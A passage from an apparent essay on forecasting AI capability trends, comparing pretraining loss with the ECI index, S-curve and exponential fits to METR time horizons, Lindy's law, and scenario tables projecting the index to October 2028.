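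For separating the drivers, its blind spot is useful. Since the loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, a rise in capability at constant loss must come from later training or from more computing at answer time. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability on Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
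| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss barely moved.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. For OpenAI, then, pretraining contributed almost nothing to the first reasoning models and probably much more to the 2026 models, yet the index kept rising at a similar pace.

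The fast fall in OpenAI's loss may not last. A pseudonymous commenter argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not yet fully used. A backlog alone doesn't quite explain the size of the fall, since two years at the old rate comes to 0.044, while the new rate gives about 0.12 from February to November 2026. But the stall would also have lowered the old rate, so the explanation remains plausible. If it is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again.

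Anthropic's released models show no such break. Their loss, measured on different text, fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 in November 2026. That is a fall of 0.027, 0.016 and 0.022 per year over the three periods. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speed-up in capability came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI did. These rates fit that suggestion fairly well, because pretraining did not improve unusually fast when capability did. However, a given fall in loss may correspond to a larger gain in capability when loss is already low, and the loss of Anthropic's unreleased models fell faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November.

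Kaplan adds that pretraining loss would be a poor basis for a binding limit. A developer gives up almost nothing by making the loss look worse, for example by changing how training winds down, since no customer pays directly for a low loss. Making a model look worse on the ECI requires either a worse product or false reporting. Kaplan therefore wants developers to track the loss alongside the ECI and other measures.

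### An S-curve for the time horizon

If each driver eventually runs out, the whole trend may be the lower part of an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), using METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They report that Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, found its inflection point (where growth begins to slow) far in the future, and ruled out an early plateau.

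Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid curve h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

The comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimises errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5 is larger than GPT-4's entire horizon, so the newest models almost entirely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data they had fitted. They wanted only to show that a plateau was plausible.

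Their more detailed version has two components:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base capability and reasoning components both follow S-curves over time, and the reasoning component applies only to reasoning models. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were levelling off just as reasoning took over, so the combined trend looked exponential.

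They also prove that when S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied, the product's exponential growth rate falls as the curves level off one after another. With three curves, the logarithm of the product rises by about three units per unit of time while all three grow exponentially, then by about two, then one, then zero. A trend made of successive technologies can therefore look smooth for a long time, but it slows unless new ones keep arriving. The ECI roughly follows the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same reasoning applies to it, except that the components are added instead of multiplied.

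### How the S-curve has done since

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fitted curve's inflection point was in June 2025, when the curve must have been near two hours, between o3's horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5's of 138 minutes, so its ceiling was a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the newest model in the fit, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks.

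METR's revised tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about 55%, which would raise the S-curve's ceiling to about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the day after Ge and colleagues posted their paper. Cotra gives its horizon as about 12 hours, though the lower limit of 5.3 hours is still under that ceiling. By November 2026 the best models' horizons were about a working week, nearly seven times the ceiling. Estimates of such long horizons are imprecise, but the gap is large enough to show that the single S-curve was wrong.

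The two-component version did better because it stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon gives about seven hours by then. With reasoning at its midpoint and base capability nearly flat, the horizon could roughly double once more, to about 14 hours, or 21 hours on the revised tasks, which is about half a working week. OpenAI's falling pretraining loss also contradicts the idea that base models had levelled off permanently. The broader argument still holds, since Ge and colleagues said growth would continue if new breakthroughs arrived, and the recovery of pretraining may count as one.

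Scott Alexander replied to the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but denies that this lets us predict when. He compares the paper to United Nations projections of birth rates and to forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly and wrongly predicted that a trend was about to flatten. He also gives an example that supports Ge and colleagues, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to build the next generation.

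Alexander recommends Lindy's law for people who don't understand what causes a trend. The law gives a trend a 50% chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, seven years ago, the median estimate is that it will continue for another seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%.

The estimate from Lindy's law depends heavily on when the trend began. If we mean the growth of 14 points a year that began with reasoning models in September 2024, the trend is just over two years old, and the law gives it an almost 50% chance of ending within two more years. Lindy's law is a reasonable response to the argument that a plateau must be near because every trend eventually plateaus. It is of little help in predicting whether a particular rate will last for a particular period, and here we know something about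 the causes.

### Testing the forecast on the past

Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose this date as the hardest case because reasoning models were just arriving. Every model that later set a record was a reasoning model.

How far GPT-5 exceeded the earlier trend depends on how one draws the line. GPT-5 scored 150. A line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024, rising at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year that Epoch AI estimated, reaches 139 by GPT-5's release, which is 11 points too low. A line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 133, which is 17 points too low. At the newer rate, those gaps represent between nine months and more than a year of progress. A change in what drives the trend can therefore make a straight-line forecast wrong within a year,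 and in this case progress was faster than forecast.

The more recent forecast has been more accurate. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the record rose by 24 points in 15 months, or 19 points a year. Ho and colleagues' rates were 0.55 units a year overall and 0.689 since the 2024 break, or about 13 and 16 points a year. At those rates, the record would have risen by 16 and 21 points, so the actual gain was 3 to 8 points larger than expected.

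Several things make that excess hard to interpret. The published index uses newer data, more benchmarks and a different fit than the paper did. GPT-5 is also one of the two anchors, so an error in the spacing between them would distort the gain. The comparison also ends at the highest score so far. If we end it two months earlier, at GPT-6 Astra, the gain is 19 points in 13 months, or between 17 and 18 a year.

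The time horizon offers a rough check from outside the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. On the revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 3.6 hours and GPT-6 Astra's is about 40, a gain of about 3.5 doublings. The two models are 19 ECI points apart, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling, close to the original figure.

### The forecast for October 2028

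Ho and colleagues extended the line three years from the time of writing and forecast a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028, which converts to an ECI of about 192 with the anchors at 1.81 and 2.65. The line passes through about 167 in November 2026, so Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is roughly half a year ahead of it. The record now needs to rise by only about 9 points a year to reach 192 by October 2028.

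We can use the compute equation to see what might make the index rise faster or slower. The table starts from 174 in November 2026 and keeps k at 0.168.

| Assumption | ECI points a year | ECI in October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts continue as Ho and colleagues estimated | 13 | 199 |
| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like additions to the chip supply | 11 | 195 |
| Training compute stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 7 | 188 |
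| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year and b rises twice as fast | 18 | 208 |

The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. If Claude Fable 5.2's score is partly luck, all four are a few points too high. The third row is probably optimistic about algorithms, since research also needs compute. The last row could apply if AI speeds up AI research. Ho and colleagues say their forecast might fail if this happens or if training compute grows more slowly.

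Deliberate restraint may also slow the trend. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to less than two points, so only much longer pauses would be clearly visible on the chart. The next few months look more certain than later years because Anthropic already has an unreleased model that scores 186.3 on the AECI, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2.

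The practical meaning of an ECI of 192 is much less clear. Ho and colleagues translate their forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But their published formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of continuous work or 48 40-hour weeks. They fitted the formula to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so by 2028 it would have to hold for horizons hundreds of times longer than any they could test.
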